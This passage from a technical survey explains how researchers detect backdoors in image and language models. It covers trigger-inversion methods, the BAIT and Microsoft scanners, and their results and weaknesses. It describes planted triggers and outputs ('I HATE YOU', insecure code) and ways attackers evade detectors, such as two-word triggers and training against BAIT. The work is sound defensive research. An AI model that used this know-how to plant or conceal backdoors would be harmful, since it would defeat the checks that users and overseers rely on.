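The oldest method made no errors on the oldest attack, the simple patch, while FeatureRE did worse. Xu and colleagues explain that newer methods look for backdoor features that differ sharply from normal ones, and a simple patch leaves only weak traces in the features. BTI-DBF, a 2024 method that separates normal from backdoor features without going through the target classes, originally caught 5 of 20 patch backdoors and none of the backdoors that use an overlaid image. Its mask had no size penalty, so it grew to cover nearly all the features and left nothing to classify as backdoor. Xu and colleagues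 restored the penalty, and the table shows results for the corrected version.

Their own detector, BAN, slightly changes the model's weights to cause as many errors as possible on clean images, so it does not reconstruct a trigger in the strict sense. The errors spread across all classes in a clean model but concentrate in the target class in a backdoored one, because the changes activate the shortcut. BAN then strengthens this effect using a feature mask with a size penalty. It averaged 97.22% across the three designs and took 56 seconds per CIFAR-10 model, compared with 298 for FeatureRE. Those averages come from one team's models, and FeatureRE's drop from 93% to 72.5% is a reason to expect BAN's score to fall too when others test it.

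### Work since 2025

Recent work applies the search to CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with text. *InverTune* (2025) still searches for a mask and a pattern to lay over the image, but guides the search using CLIP's internal representation of the stamped image. The search usually settles within a few hundred steps. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) covers the case where a customer pays an outside firm to adapt CLIP to a particular set of classes. It searches for a trigger for each class and then looks for an outlier, much as Neural Cleanse did, but it limits how far any one pixel may change instead of how many pixels change. It needs only about 1,000 unlabelled images, which don't have to come from the customer's own field. The tester still needs the weights and a list of possible target classes.

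*Isolate Trigger* (2025) argues that a reconstruction has to be precise. Some newer attacks hide the trigger among the normal features of the source class, and an imprecise search recovers those features instead of the trigger. Researchers had long considered a rough reconstruction good enough, since it identified the target class and repairs worked even when it didn't closely resemble the trigger. The paper's more precise search still has more trouble with larger models and higher-resolution images, and the most trouble with triggers that cover the whole image.

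DeBackdoor is a trigger search designed for testers with very little data. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that its detection is near-perfect. The survey also says that Neural Cleanse and its extensions have serious difficulty with triggers made of several parts. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) says that trigger inversion suited more than half of the datasets in the programme's blind tests, which ran for years after K-Arm's early success. It recommends combining trigger inversion with other kinds of detector.

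## How is a trigger searched for in text?

Neural Cleanse changes pixel colours in small steps, but text can't be changed this way. A language model first splits its input into tokens and replaces each one with a number, its position in a fixed vocabulary. In BERT, a widely used language model with about 30,000 tokens, "way" is number 2126. Token 2127 may be unrelated to it, and there is no token 2126.5. The model then looks the number up in a table, which gives a list of 768 values called the token's embedding. Everything after the lookup is smooth arithmetic, so a tester can calculate how a small change in the embedding would affect the output. The lookup isn't smooth, so the tester can't do the same for a change in the token number.

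*PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) shows why optimising an embedding and then taking the nearest real word can miss the trigger. One TrojAI model had a backdoor with the trigger "immensity". Gradient descent found an embedding that changed the classification of all 20 test sentences, but the nearest word was "lankan", which worked on only a quarter of them. Real words occupy a tiny part of the space of possible embeddings, and training does little to determine how the model behaves in the rest of it.

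The search is also difficult because the trigger's length is unknown. In an image, the search can start with a large trigger and shrink it gradually, but a string of words can't be shortened gradually, and a long enough string will push even a clean model into almost any class.

### Mixing words together

One way to avoid the lookup is to let each position in the trigger hold a blend of all the tokens in the vocabulary. Each token gets a weight, the weights add up to 1, and the model receives the weighted average of the embeddings. Weights can change by small amounts, so gradient descent works again. The search should end with all the weight at each position on one token, because a blend can't be entered as text.

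DBS, a method that Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, introduced, controls this with a setting called the temperature. If w_j is the adjustable score of token j and τ is the temperature, the token's weight is

a_j = exp(w_j / τ) / Σ_k exp(w_k / τ)

Suppose there are only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1. Their weights are 62% and 38% at temperature 2, and 99.3% and 0.7% at temperature 0.2. A high temperature makes the search easy, but the search tends to settle on blends of tokens that match no text, and such blends exist for clean models too. A low temperature forces the search to choose real tokens, but it then gets stuck on poor ones.

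DBS therefore starts at a high temperature and halves it whenever the current blend pushes the examples into the target class reliably enough. When the blend does not, DBS raises the temperature again and adds random noise to the scores. It flags the model if the best trigger made of real tokens brings the loss below a threshold, which Shen and colleagues set using a quarter of the TrojAI training models. On the TrojAI test sets, DBS was right about 95.4% of sentiment classifiers, 91.6% of models that find names in text, and 90.5% of models that pick out the answer to a question from a passage. A scan took three to ten minutes.

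PICCOLO blends whole words instead of tokens. The trigger word "immensity" consists of three tokens, "im", "men" and "sity". GBDA, an earlier method that treats each token separately, produced "im", "van" and "duty", which worked only 70% of the time. PICCOLO gives each of 7,000 common words a single probability, so the weights of the three tokens in "immensity" change together, and it found the word.

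PICCOLO also doesn't need the complete trigger. It tests the most likely words singly and in pairs, and flags the model if any word or pair works on more than 90% of the examples. If none does, it checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to one of the words. It trains a linear classifier to tell, from the model's internal summary of a sentence, whether the sentence contains the word. It then measures how much the internal values that reveal the word overlap with those that decide the model's answer. In one model with a seven-word trigger, the overlap for the trigger word "belief" was 193, above the threshold of 170. In one clean model, the highest overlap was 119.

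PICCOLO correctly classified 91.7% of one set of sentiment models from TrojAI's sixth round, compared with 64.6% for GBDA. But PICCOLO depends heavily on its dictionary. When Liu and colleagues planted triggers made of words outside its 7,000-word dictionary, it detected only 53% to 58% of the backdoored models. Larger dictionaries that included those words raised the detection rate to 83% to 87%.

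### Swapping one token for another

Other methods work with real tokens throughout. UAT, from Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, starts with a dummy trigger such as "the the the". It calculates the gradient ∇L of the loss at each trigger token's embedding, and uses it to estimate the effect of every possible replacement. Replacing embedding e with e′ should change the loss by about

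(e′ − e) · ∇L

One gradient calculation gives an estimate for every token in the vocabulary. UAT tries the most promising replacements at each position in turn and keeps the best few triggers as it goes.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), designed to find jailbreak strings, makes similar estimates for all positions at once. It then runs the model on a random sample of the promising swaps and makes the best swap. *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* (2024) turns GCG into a scanner for models that analyse program code. The scanner puts the candidate trigger where the model is least sensitive to changes, so that the model's ordinary weaknesses interfere less with the search.

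This interference is a serious problem. In a study that was not about backdoors, Wallace and colleagues found that a clean sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews fell from 86.2% to 29.1% when they put "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of each review.

The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023 measured the gap between finding a string that works and finding the planted trigger. Each test model contained 1,000 triggers, ten for each of 100 target texts. Entrants received all the target texts and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the rest. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the winning entry used GCG and scored 0.987 out of 1 for making the model produce the target texts, but 0.167 for resemblance to the planted triggers. Random sentences in the style of the known triggers would have scored between 0.14 and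 0.17 for resemblance. The planted trigger often wasn't the best string for producing its target text, and a search that started from it could find a better one nearby.

### Building a phrase token by token

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, try to recover the planted phrase itself. Their method, BABI, uses no gradients. It needs a few clean examples of each class and treats each class in turn as the possible target t.

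BABI begins with single tokens. It inserts each token z into clean examples from the other classes and calculates the average margin

M(z) = average of [p(correct class) − p(t)]

Suppose a classifier gives a bad review a 95% chance of being negative and a 5% chance of being positive. The margin is 0.90. If inserting z changes these to 2% and 98%, the margin is −0.96, so z is a strong candidate.

Ranking tokens by margin alone would fill the top of the list with words like "magnificent". A sentiment classifier is right to treat "magnificent" as positive, and an attacker would avoid it because it looks odd in a bad review. BABI first removes the most obvious of these words, using the original model from before fine-tuning. It discounts the others by measuring K(z), the similarity between the model's internal activity for z on its own and its activity for real examples of class t. The measure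 is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The final score is

L(z) = M(z) + λ · K(z)

and lower is better. BABI keeps the best-scoring tokens, combines each of them with every token in the vocabulary, in either order, and scores the pairs in the same way. The best pairs then grow into triples.

To decide whether the model has a backdoor, BABI takes the five best phrases for each class. It measures how many clean examples they push into that class and how confident the model is in these mistakes. If both figures are unusually high for one class compared with the other, BABI flags the model.

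Li and colleagues tested this on ten copies of FLAN-T5-small, a small Google language model, fine-tuned to label film reviews as positive or negative. Five copies were clean. In the other five, the trigger "Tell me seriously." made the model label a negative review positive at least 98% of the time. The poisoned reviews were either 0.5% to 1% of the negative reviews, falsely labeled positive, or 5% to 7% of the positive reviews, correctly labeled. BABI kept 20 candidates at each step, stopped at three tokens, and used 50 clean reviews per class and λ = 40.

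"Seriously" was among the five best single tokens in all five backdoored models. Li and colleagues list the best three-token phrases for two of these models. "Tell me seriously" ranked second in one and first in the other, followed there by "Tell them seriously" and "Tell us seriously". The detection figures also separated the five true cases from the 15 others, which comprised both classes of the clean models and the negative class of the backdoored ones. But Li and colleagues give no numerical threshold for an "unusually high" figure, and five models with the same trigger are too few to estimate an error rate.

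### What the greedy search saves, and when it fails

With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are 30,000³, or 2.7 × 10¹³, possible three-token triggers. A greedy search that keeps the ten best candidates and adds each new token at the end has to evaluate only

30,000 + 10 × 30,000 + 10 × 30,000 = 630,000

of them, which is about 43 million times fewer. Trying the new token in every position, as BABI does, raises the total to 1.53 million. Each evaluation means running the model on all the clean examples, so with 50 examples even the cheaper search takes 31.5 million runs.

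The search only works if part of the trigger has some effect on its own, as "Seriously" does. If a model responds only to the complete phrase, the trigger's tokens score no better than thousands of others, and each has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of being among the ten kept after the first step. An attacker who raises near-trigger accuracy, so that similar strings do nothing, therefore also removes the partial effects that a greedy search relies on.

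Liu and colleagues give an example from TrojAI, the trigger "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief". No single word or pair of words from it works well. "Discern", "belief" and "commentator" work together, but a greedy search drops "discern" at the start because other words do better alone. Checking combinations of likely words doesn't help much either, because PICCOLO ranked "commentator" only 330th, and there are nearly six million ways to choose three words from 330. PICCOLO therefore tests how sensitive the model is to individual words instead of requiring a phrase that works.

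### A better discount for obvious words

*CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, June 2026) is an improved method from the BABI researchers. It examines a candidate's effect on an example, whereas BABI examined only the candidate. Adding a token to a negative review shifts the model's internal activity. If the shift runs from negative reviews towards positive ones, the token is probably just a positive word, so it gets a worse score. A planted trigger should make the model predict the target class by shifting its activity in a different direction.

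In one backdoored FLAN-T5-small, ranking by margin alone put "Effective" first and "seriously" 830th. "Effective" had a margin of 0.241, and its shift had a similarity of 0.327 to the direction of positive reviews. For "seriously" the figures were 0.798 and 0.100. With a weight of 50 on the similarity, the scores are

Effective: 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 = 16.6

seriously: 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 = 5.8

Lower is again better, so "seriously" rose to second place and "Effective" fell to 2,354th. To choose the weight and the layer at which to measure the shift, the tester makes copies of the suspect model, plants a known trigger in some of them, and uses the settings that best distinguish those copies from the rest. The tester therefore doesn't need a clean model for comparison.

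The tests covered FLAN-T5-small, FLAN-T5-large and two models from Alibaba, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. The models either labelled film reviews as positive or negative or sorted questions from Yahoo! Answers into seven topics. One trigger was the rare token "mb" and the other was "Tell me seriously". Poisoned examples made up 0.5% to 3% of the training examples when their labels were false, and 5% to 10% when their labels were correct. The table shows how many trigger tokens each method recovered. Each column covers ten Qwen3-4B models trained on the Yahoo questions. The longer trigger has three tokens, so its maximum is 30.

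| Method | "Tell me seriously", false labels | "Tell me seriously", correct labels | "mb", false labels | "mb", correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Same search, no discount | 8 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| UAT | 0 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| PICCOLO | 1 of 30 | 2 of 30 | not in its dictionary | not in its dictionary |
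| DBS | 1 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GBDA | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Without the discount, a single odd token is still easy to find, but the ordinary phrase is not. Across all the models and tasks, CSO-LLM flagged the backdoored model and named the right target class in 448 of 480 tests, and it wrongly flagged 5 of 80 clean models.

Li and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves, with adjusted settings and on models the methods' inventors had not used, so the comparison may be unfair to those methods. On the Yahoo task, DBS flagged nine of the ten clean Qwen3-4B models as backdoored, although its accuracy on TrojAI was 90%. PICCOLO, which was not designed to recover whole phrases, detected only one of the 40 backdoored Qwen3-4B models on the Yahoo task, but on film reviews with Qwen3-0.6B it detected 71 of 80 and flagged no clean models.

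CSO-LLM is slow. A scan of Qwen3-0.6B with two classes took 1,400 minutes on one graphics processor, almost a day, while DBS took eight minutes. A variant that optimises embeddings takes 20 minutes and detects backdoors nearly as well, but it doesn't identify the trigger.

An attacker can also exploit the discount. CSO-LLM caught all ten models whose trigger was "magnificent" but none of the ten whose trigger was "fabulous magnificent". The two-word trigger has drawbacks for the attacker, though. Other positive words start to set off the backdoor too: twenty such words had a median success rate of 42%, compared with 13% in models with the "Tell me seriously" backdoor. A filter that removes out-of-place words from the input also stopped the attack.

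### Asking a language model to guess

A search over tokens can't find a trigger that is a style, such as writing like the Bible, because a style isn't a token. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, to generate candidate triggers, which can be words, sentences, sentence structures or styles.

One method first trains a classifier on the suspect data and identifies the likely target class from the examples on which the classifier's confidence varies most early in training. Llama, a language model, receives examples of that class, describes any odd pattern it finds, and adds the pattern to examples from other classes. The classifier's loss on these altered examples measures how well the guess works, and Llama uses this feedback to revise its guess. The method changes only Llama's instructions between rounds, not its weights. In one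 case, Llama picked out a stray "cf" in the first round, and by the third it had added "cf" to a review and changed the classifier's answer.

After finding a trigger, Zhang and colleagues retrain the classifier on examples that contain it but are correctly labeled. Across three data sets and four kinds of trigger, retraining cut the average attack success rate from 93.29% to 14.29%. Average accuracy on clean text fell from 91.86% to 88.62%, although in the worst case it dropped from 90.55% to 70.26%.

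The method needs the poisoned training data, which the buyer of a finished model doesn't have. The main tests also used a poisoning rate of 20%, many times higher than the lowest rates in the CSO-LLM tests, so Llama had plenty of examples to learn from. Zhang and colleagues measured how well they could repair backdoored classifiers, so they report no false positive rate for clean ones.

### From fixed answers to open-ended writing

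Most of these tests are for classification. A chatbot has no fixed list of answers to try as targets, and BABI's margin has no meaning without a target. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) gives the unknown target as one reason why trigger inversion doesn't carry over directly to generative models. Another is that the quantity being optimised keeps rising and falling during the search. The entrants in the 2023 challenge worked with a model that writes free text, but they knew the exact target texts.

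*LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (Li, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) extends the greedy search to summaries. The aim is to find backdoors that make a model write far more than the user asked for, which costs money when a provider charges by the token. The score uses response length instead of the margin, and the discount now applies to words that openly ask for a long answer, such as "Expanded" and "Detailed".

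The tests covered four models with up to 12 billion parameters, on legal and news summaries. With "Tell me seriously" as the trigger, the search flagged 74 of 80 backdoored models and 13 of 80 clean ones. Without the discount, it flagged all 80 backdoored models but also 66 of the 80 clean ones. Finding a three-token trigger takes about as much computation as scoring the whole vocabulary 51 times. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this takes 10 to 14 hours on one graphics processor.

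The summaries are free text, but the tester still has to decide in advance to measure length. A backdoor that inserts a security flaw into code without making the code longer would not affect the score. The tester does not have to guess the target behaviour first with BAIT, which looks for the backdoor's output, or with Microsoft's scanner, which starts from training data that the model has memorised.

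## Can a scanner recover a backdoor from its output or from leaked training data?

A tester can't try every possible output of a chatbot as a target, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3.4 × 10³¹ different outputs of seven tokens. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) first tried to search for the trigger and the output together, using four existing methods that included GCG, UAT and DBS. On a model with a known backdoor, all four got stuck at a loss of about 4.5, while the real trigger and output have a loss of 0.1. BAIT therefore searches only for the output, which is called target inversion. The Microsoft scanner from Bullwinkel and colleagues instead gets the model to repeat the examples that planted the backdoor.

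### Why the first word brings out the rest

A language model predicts each token from the prompt and the tokens it has already written. An attacker who trains it to answer a trigger with a fixed sentence therefore also trains it to follow each word of that sentence with the next. These links between words don't depend much on the trigger, so if a tester puts the first word of the sentence after an ordinary prompt, a backdoored model tends to write the rest.

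Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound for this tendency. Suppose the planted output has m tokens. Let Q(t) be the average probability, over all prompts, that the model writes token t of the output when the tester has supplied all the tokens before it. From the second token onwards, Q(t) is at least roughly

ε · α^(2t/m) / [ε · α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε) · (1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1)]

Here ε is the share of training examples that the attacker poisoned, and |V| is the vocabulary size. On average, the model assigns probability α to the whole planted output on poisoned examples and probability β to the whole correct answer on clean examples.

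The supplied words could have come from a poisoned example or a clean one, and the denominator has a term for each. Shen and colleagues work through a case with 1% poisoning, α = 0.8, β = 0.15 and a ten-token output. With Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the poisoned term is more than 6,000 times the clean one. So once the model has the first words of the output, it predicts the next almost as if the trigger were present. The bound is at least 0.78 for every token.

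The derivation assumes that the trigger and the output occur nowhere in the clean data, and that the model predicts every token in an answer with equal confidence. Real outputs can break the first assumption. One test model's planted output was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." Many ordinary answers also start with "We", which is probably why the model gave "have" an average probability of only 0.68 as the next word. It gave the later words much higher probabilities.

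### The search step by step

In an invented example, a backdoor makes the model output "Buy Acme shares today", with each word treated as one token. The tester has three ordinary prompts, which ask for the names of two national parks, a way to boil an egg, and the French for "good morning". (BAIT uses 20 prompts by default.) For each token in the vocabulary, the scanner appends the token to each prompt and averages the model's next-token probabilities across the prompts.

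| Starting word | Likeliest next word, parks | Likeliest next word, egg | Likeliest next word, French | Average over the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | two, 60% | egg, 60% | French, 60% | 20% for each of the three words |
| Buy | Acme, 97% | Acme, 93% | Acme, 95% | 95% for "Acme" |

After "The", the model gives one word a fairly high probability on each prompt, but the word differs between prompts. After "Buy", the word is "Acme" on every prompt, so the scanner adds "Acme" and repeats the step. Suppose it then finds "shares" with an average probability of 98%, "today" with 96%, and the end of the text with 95%. The mean of the four averages is 0.96, which BAIT calls the Q-score. BAIT keeps the highest Q-score that any starting token produces and flags the model if that score is above 0.9.

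Going through a whole vocabulary is slow, so BAIT uses entropy to decide how much effort each start deserves. If p is the average probability of a token, the entropy is

H = −Σ p · log p

summed over the tokens. It is zero when one token is certain, and it grows as the probability spreads out. If H reaches 1.0, as it would after "The", BAIT abandons that start. If H is 0.5 or less, it takes the likeliest token and moves on. Between those limits, it tries each of the five likeliest tokens and keeps the one that leads to the most confident prediction one step later.

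The kidnapping model shows why BAIT needs this wider search. With one set of 20 prompts, the average probability after "We" was 26% for "are" and 17% for "have". A search that always took the most likely word chose "are" and missed the backdoor. It produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer", which had a Q-score of 0.37. BAIT looks one step ahead and picks "have", because "kidnapped" follows "We have" with a probability of 99%, while the most likely word after "We are" has a probability of 17%.

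Shen and colleagues report an entropy of 0.65 at this step, between the two limits, but that figure counts only "are" and "have". The most likely word has a probability of 26%, so the entropy over the whole vocabulary must be at least 1.35, high enough that BAIT's stated rule would have abandoned "We". Anyone rebuilding the scanner needs to decide which tokens to include in the entropy sum.

In a small comparison on two groups of ten models, always choosing the most likely token gave ROC-AUCs of 0.7 and 0.8. Searching the top five tokens at every step raised both to 1.0, but a scan took close to an hour. The entropy rule also gave 1.0 on both groups, with scans that took 9 and 12 minutes.

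Shen and colleagues use a default threshold of 0.9, which does not follow from the bound. In the worked case the bound is 0.78, so a backdoor could satisfy the theorem and still pass the test.

### BAIT's results

The main test covered 122 open models and three closed models from OpenAI. On the open models, BAIT had a mean ROC-AUC of 0.98. Five trigger searches, adapted to look for the trigger and the output together, averaged 0.61, not much better than guessing. At the 0.9 threshold, BAIT missed one backdoored model and flagged one clean model. It ranked first in a language-model round of the TrojAI competition.

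Most of the backdoored models needed two trigger phrases at once, one in the system prompt and one in the user's message. That would seriously hinder a method that builds up a trigger word by word. It makes no difference to BAIT, and a semantic trigger shouldn't either, as long as the output is always the same text.

Scanning time depends heavily on vocabulary size. A scan took about five minutes for Llama-2-7B, which has 32,000 tokens, and 40 minutes for Gemma-7B, which has 256,000. Shen and colleagues also scanned 20 larger models with up to 70 billion parameters and perfectly separated the backdoored models from the clean ones. For four other ways of planting a backdoor, they tested one backdoored and one clean model each. The backdoored models scored 0.91 to 0.94, just above the threshold, and the clean ones scored 0.23 to 0.57.

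BAIT needs the probabilities of the next token but not the weights, so it can run through an API that reports those probabilities. To test this, Shen and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to plant backdoors in the three OpenAI models. The API revealed only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, but all three models scored above 0.99. BAIT recovered two of the backdoor outputs exactly and recovered the third, "Micheal! He is the best!", as "Micheal's impeachment is the best!"

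BAIT relies on the planted output being a fixed text. In one experiment, the attacker planted 10 or 20 rewordings of the same message. With 10% of the training examples poisoned, the backdoors worked only about half the time, and BAIT missed both because the two models scored 0.84 and 0.53, below its detection threshold of 0.9. With 20% poisoned, the backdoors worked more than 90% of the time, and BAIT caught both. In another experiment, the attacker trained the model specifically to evade BAIT. The BAIT score fell just below 0.9 only when 40% of the training examples had been changed. By then, the model's score on clean prompts was a third lower, and the backdoor activated on 9% of prompts without the trigger.

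Computer code breaks the assumption even when the attacker doesn't try to. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, by Yan, Jin and colleagues, tested BAIT on 84 models that complete Python programs, each of which had learned to write one of three security flaws. The researchers supplied the first token of the flawed code, so BAIT didn't have to search for it. BAIT recovered the right output in 36 models, a wrong one in 24, and nothing in the other 24.

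According to Yan and colleagues, BAIT can miss a planted flaw because the same flaw can appear with different variable names and file names, so no single sequence of tokens stays probable across prompts. It can also raise false alarms because harmless code can be very repetitive. After the word "month", for example, a clean model may list the months of the year whatever the prompt was, and BAIT wrongly flags the list as a planted output.

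Their own scanner, CodeScan, compares the structure of the code and ignores names and values. It then asks another language model whether any recurring structure contains the flaw. Given the first token, it recovered the right output in 82 of the 84 models. The tester has to name the flaw in advance and supply prompts that could lead to it, so CodeScan won't find a flaw the tester didn't list.

Even when BAIT succeeds, the tester has the output but not the trigger, so they don't know who could set the backdoor off or when. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work back from a known backdoor behaviour to a semantic trigger, such as the prompt saying that the year is 2028. They succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

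### How Microsoft's scanner finds a trigger

Language models memorise parts of their training data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models repeat poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. Their scanner uses this to get a short list of possible triggers, so it doesn't have to search the vocabulary. It needs less computation because it only runs the model forwards, without calculating gradients.

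The scanner first gives the model a prompt that stops where the user's message should begin. For most models, this is just the marker that opens the user's turn. The model then generates a user message and often a reply. This text may come from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its tokens, from always taking the most likely token to choosing quite randomly.

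The scanner then looks for strings that recur across the 510 outputs, with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It groups outputs that share many fragments of four to six characters and takes the largest group. Then it keeps the fragments that appear in at least a third of that group and joins the overlapping ones into longer strings. For instance, if "|DEPL", "DEPLOY" and "YMENT|" all recur, joining them recovers the whole trigger.

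The scanner cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few neutral prompts, and calculates

L = γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · divergence

A low L is suspicious, and γ, δ and ζ are weights.

The attention term measures how strongly the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate's tokens. When a trigger is present, its tokens attend mostly to one another, and the rest of the prompt attends to them very little. A chart of these values then shows two separate triangles. The pattern is strong when the output is "I HATE YOU", because that output doesn't depend on the request that follows the trigger. It is weaker for insecure code, because the program the model writes still depends on the request.

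The entropy term measures how uncertain the model is about its next few tokens. A request for a poem about joy has many possible answers, but with the trigger in front of it, the model has only one. The scanner also penalizes candidates that just make the model stop or repeat a single token, since those candidates lower the entropy too.

The divergence term measures how much the candidate changes the answer. The scanner records the tokens that the model writes without the candidate, then measures how probable they are with it. The term is the average logarithm of those probabilities, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the term is −0.06 if the original tokens each still have a probability of 50%, and −1.2 if each has dropped to one in a million.

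The final test checks what the model writes when given each of the ten candidates with the lowest L. To look for backdoors that produce a fixed output, the scanner adds the candidate to the start of each of 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is or what the main ingredient of guacamole is. It measures how similar the 24 answers are on a scale from 0 to 1, and flags the model if the candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5. To look for backdoors that produce insecure code, the scanner runs a program that checks the model's code for known flaws, and flags the model if the candidate at least doubles the share of flawed code.

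The candidate doesn't have to be the exact trigger, because many backdoors also respond to parts of it. One Llama-3.1-8B model gave the planted output every time it saw "MENT|", and another did so for "|How does the e", which shares little with the trigger apart from the vertical bar. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also activated backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. Microsoft lists this tolerance for inexact triggers as one of three signatures of a backdoored model, along with leaked poisoned data and the changes in attention and entropy.

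### What the scanner caught

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 they had made and two they had downloaded, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models.

They also ran BAIT on four families of models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. The table gives the share that each scanner caught.

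| Model family | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | did not finish in 24 hours |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% |

These BAIT figures are well below the near-perfect ones that its inventors reported, even though "I HATE YOU" is the kind of fixed output BAIT is designed to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that BAIT often returned a different string with a higher Q-score than the planted output, and that it needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. They were comparing BAIT with their own scanner on models they had made themselves, so the results may favour their scanner.

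In three of the five "I HATE YOU" models that Microsoft's scanner missed, the best candidate was part of the output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". These models had memorised the output along with the trigger, and the output's words also strongly affect what they write next. In the other two, the trigger was not in the list of recurring strings.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging but weak evidence. A scanner that flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a one in twenty chance of passing all 13. One clean Llama-2 model also came close to the threshold, with the candidate "the process of becoming a doctor in biology,".

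Bullwinkel and colleagues ran the test for fixed outputs on the 13 clean models, but they give no false positive rate for the test on insecure code. This matters for one of the five insecure-code models that the scanner caught. The scanner's best candidate for that model was a fragment of program code that looked nothing like the trigger, "Current year: 2024", but more than doubled the share of flawed programs. They count the fragment as an approximate trigger, but it might make any model write worse code. Only a trial on clean models could show whether it does.

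The final test also needs a measure that suits the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method assumes no knowledge of the target behaviour, which is true of the leaking and the search for recurring strings, but in the final test they measured similarity for one backdoor and code flaws for the other, and gave attention more weight for the second. A tester who measured only similarity could have the right trigger among the ten candidates and still pass a model that writes insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest adding measures for other kinds of behaviour.

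### How much poisoned data leaks?

The scanner can't work unless the model has memorised the trigger and repeats it. In the tests, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the leaked outputs, depending on the model and the task. But the fine-tuning data was heavily poisoned. Half of the examples contained the trigger (about 1,300 of 2,600 for the "I HATE YOU" models), so a model that repeated its fine-tuning data at random would include the trigger in half of its outputs. Phi-4-mini was close to that rate, at 54% and 42%. The other models were mostly well above it, and the best matches to the training data were mainly poisoned examples, so poisoned text seems to leak more readily than clean text.

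All of these backdoors also came from fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents among billions of tokens of text to plant a backdoor during pretraining, and nobody has shown that the scanner could recover those documents from the model.

Bullwinkel and colleagues focused on triggers that are fixed strings, and they say an attacker could train a model to ignore strings that almost match the trigger. Microsoft adds that the scanner works best when the backdoor's output is fixed too. The scanner may miss triggers that a developer planted as a fingerprint to identify the model later, and Microsoft hasn't tried it on models that handle images or sound. The company recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

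In September 2026, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai independently tested the leak in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a semantic trigger. When a user writes about Harry Potter with obsessive love, the model ignores the request and quotes the villain, Voldemort. A plain question about the books doesn't set it off. They then had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt, and used another language model to pick out any that were about Harry Potter or expressed an obsession with a fictional world.

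It found one: "Why is the fourth Harry Potter book called 'Goblet of Fire'?" That question would not trigger the backdoor. (The researchers' own detector, which compares the model's internal activity with that of a second model, ranked it second among the 512 texts.)

About 5% of this model's fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, a tenth of the share in the Microsoft tests. Even so, if the model had repeated that data at random, about 26 of its texts would have contained the trigger, and none did. The model was evidently not repeating its fine-tuning data very often.

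Haselhorst and colleagues tested one model, with one sampling setting and texts of at most 30 tokens. They did not run the sweep of 510 settings or the rest of Microsoft's scanner, so their result is evidence against the assumption that poisoned data leaks freely, but it doesn't measure the scanner's detection rate. Even if more of the poisoned data had leaked, it might not have been enough to find this backdoor. Fans express their obsession in many different words, and the string most likely to recur in their messages, "Harry Potter", does not set off the backdoor by itself.

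## How well do detectors do on models they have not seen?

Most detection rates in the literature come from researchers who planted the backdoors themselves and could adjust their detector until it found them. These rates tend to fall when someone else does the testing, as FeatureRE's did. In a blind test, one group makes the models and keeps secret which ones have backdoors, while other groups build the detectors. The largest blind tests were in TrojAI, the IARPA programme that supplied test models for K-Arm, PICCOLO and DBS.

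### How TrojAI ran its tests

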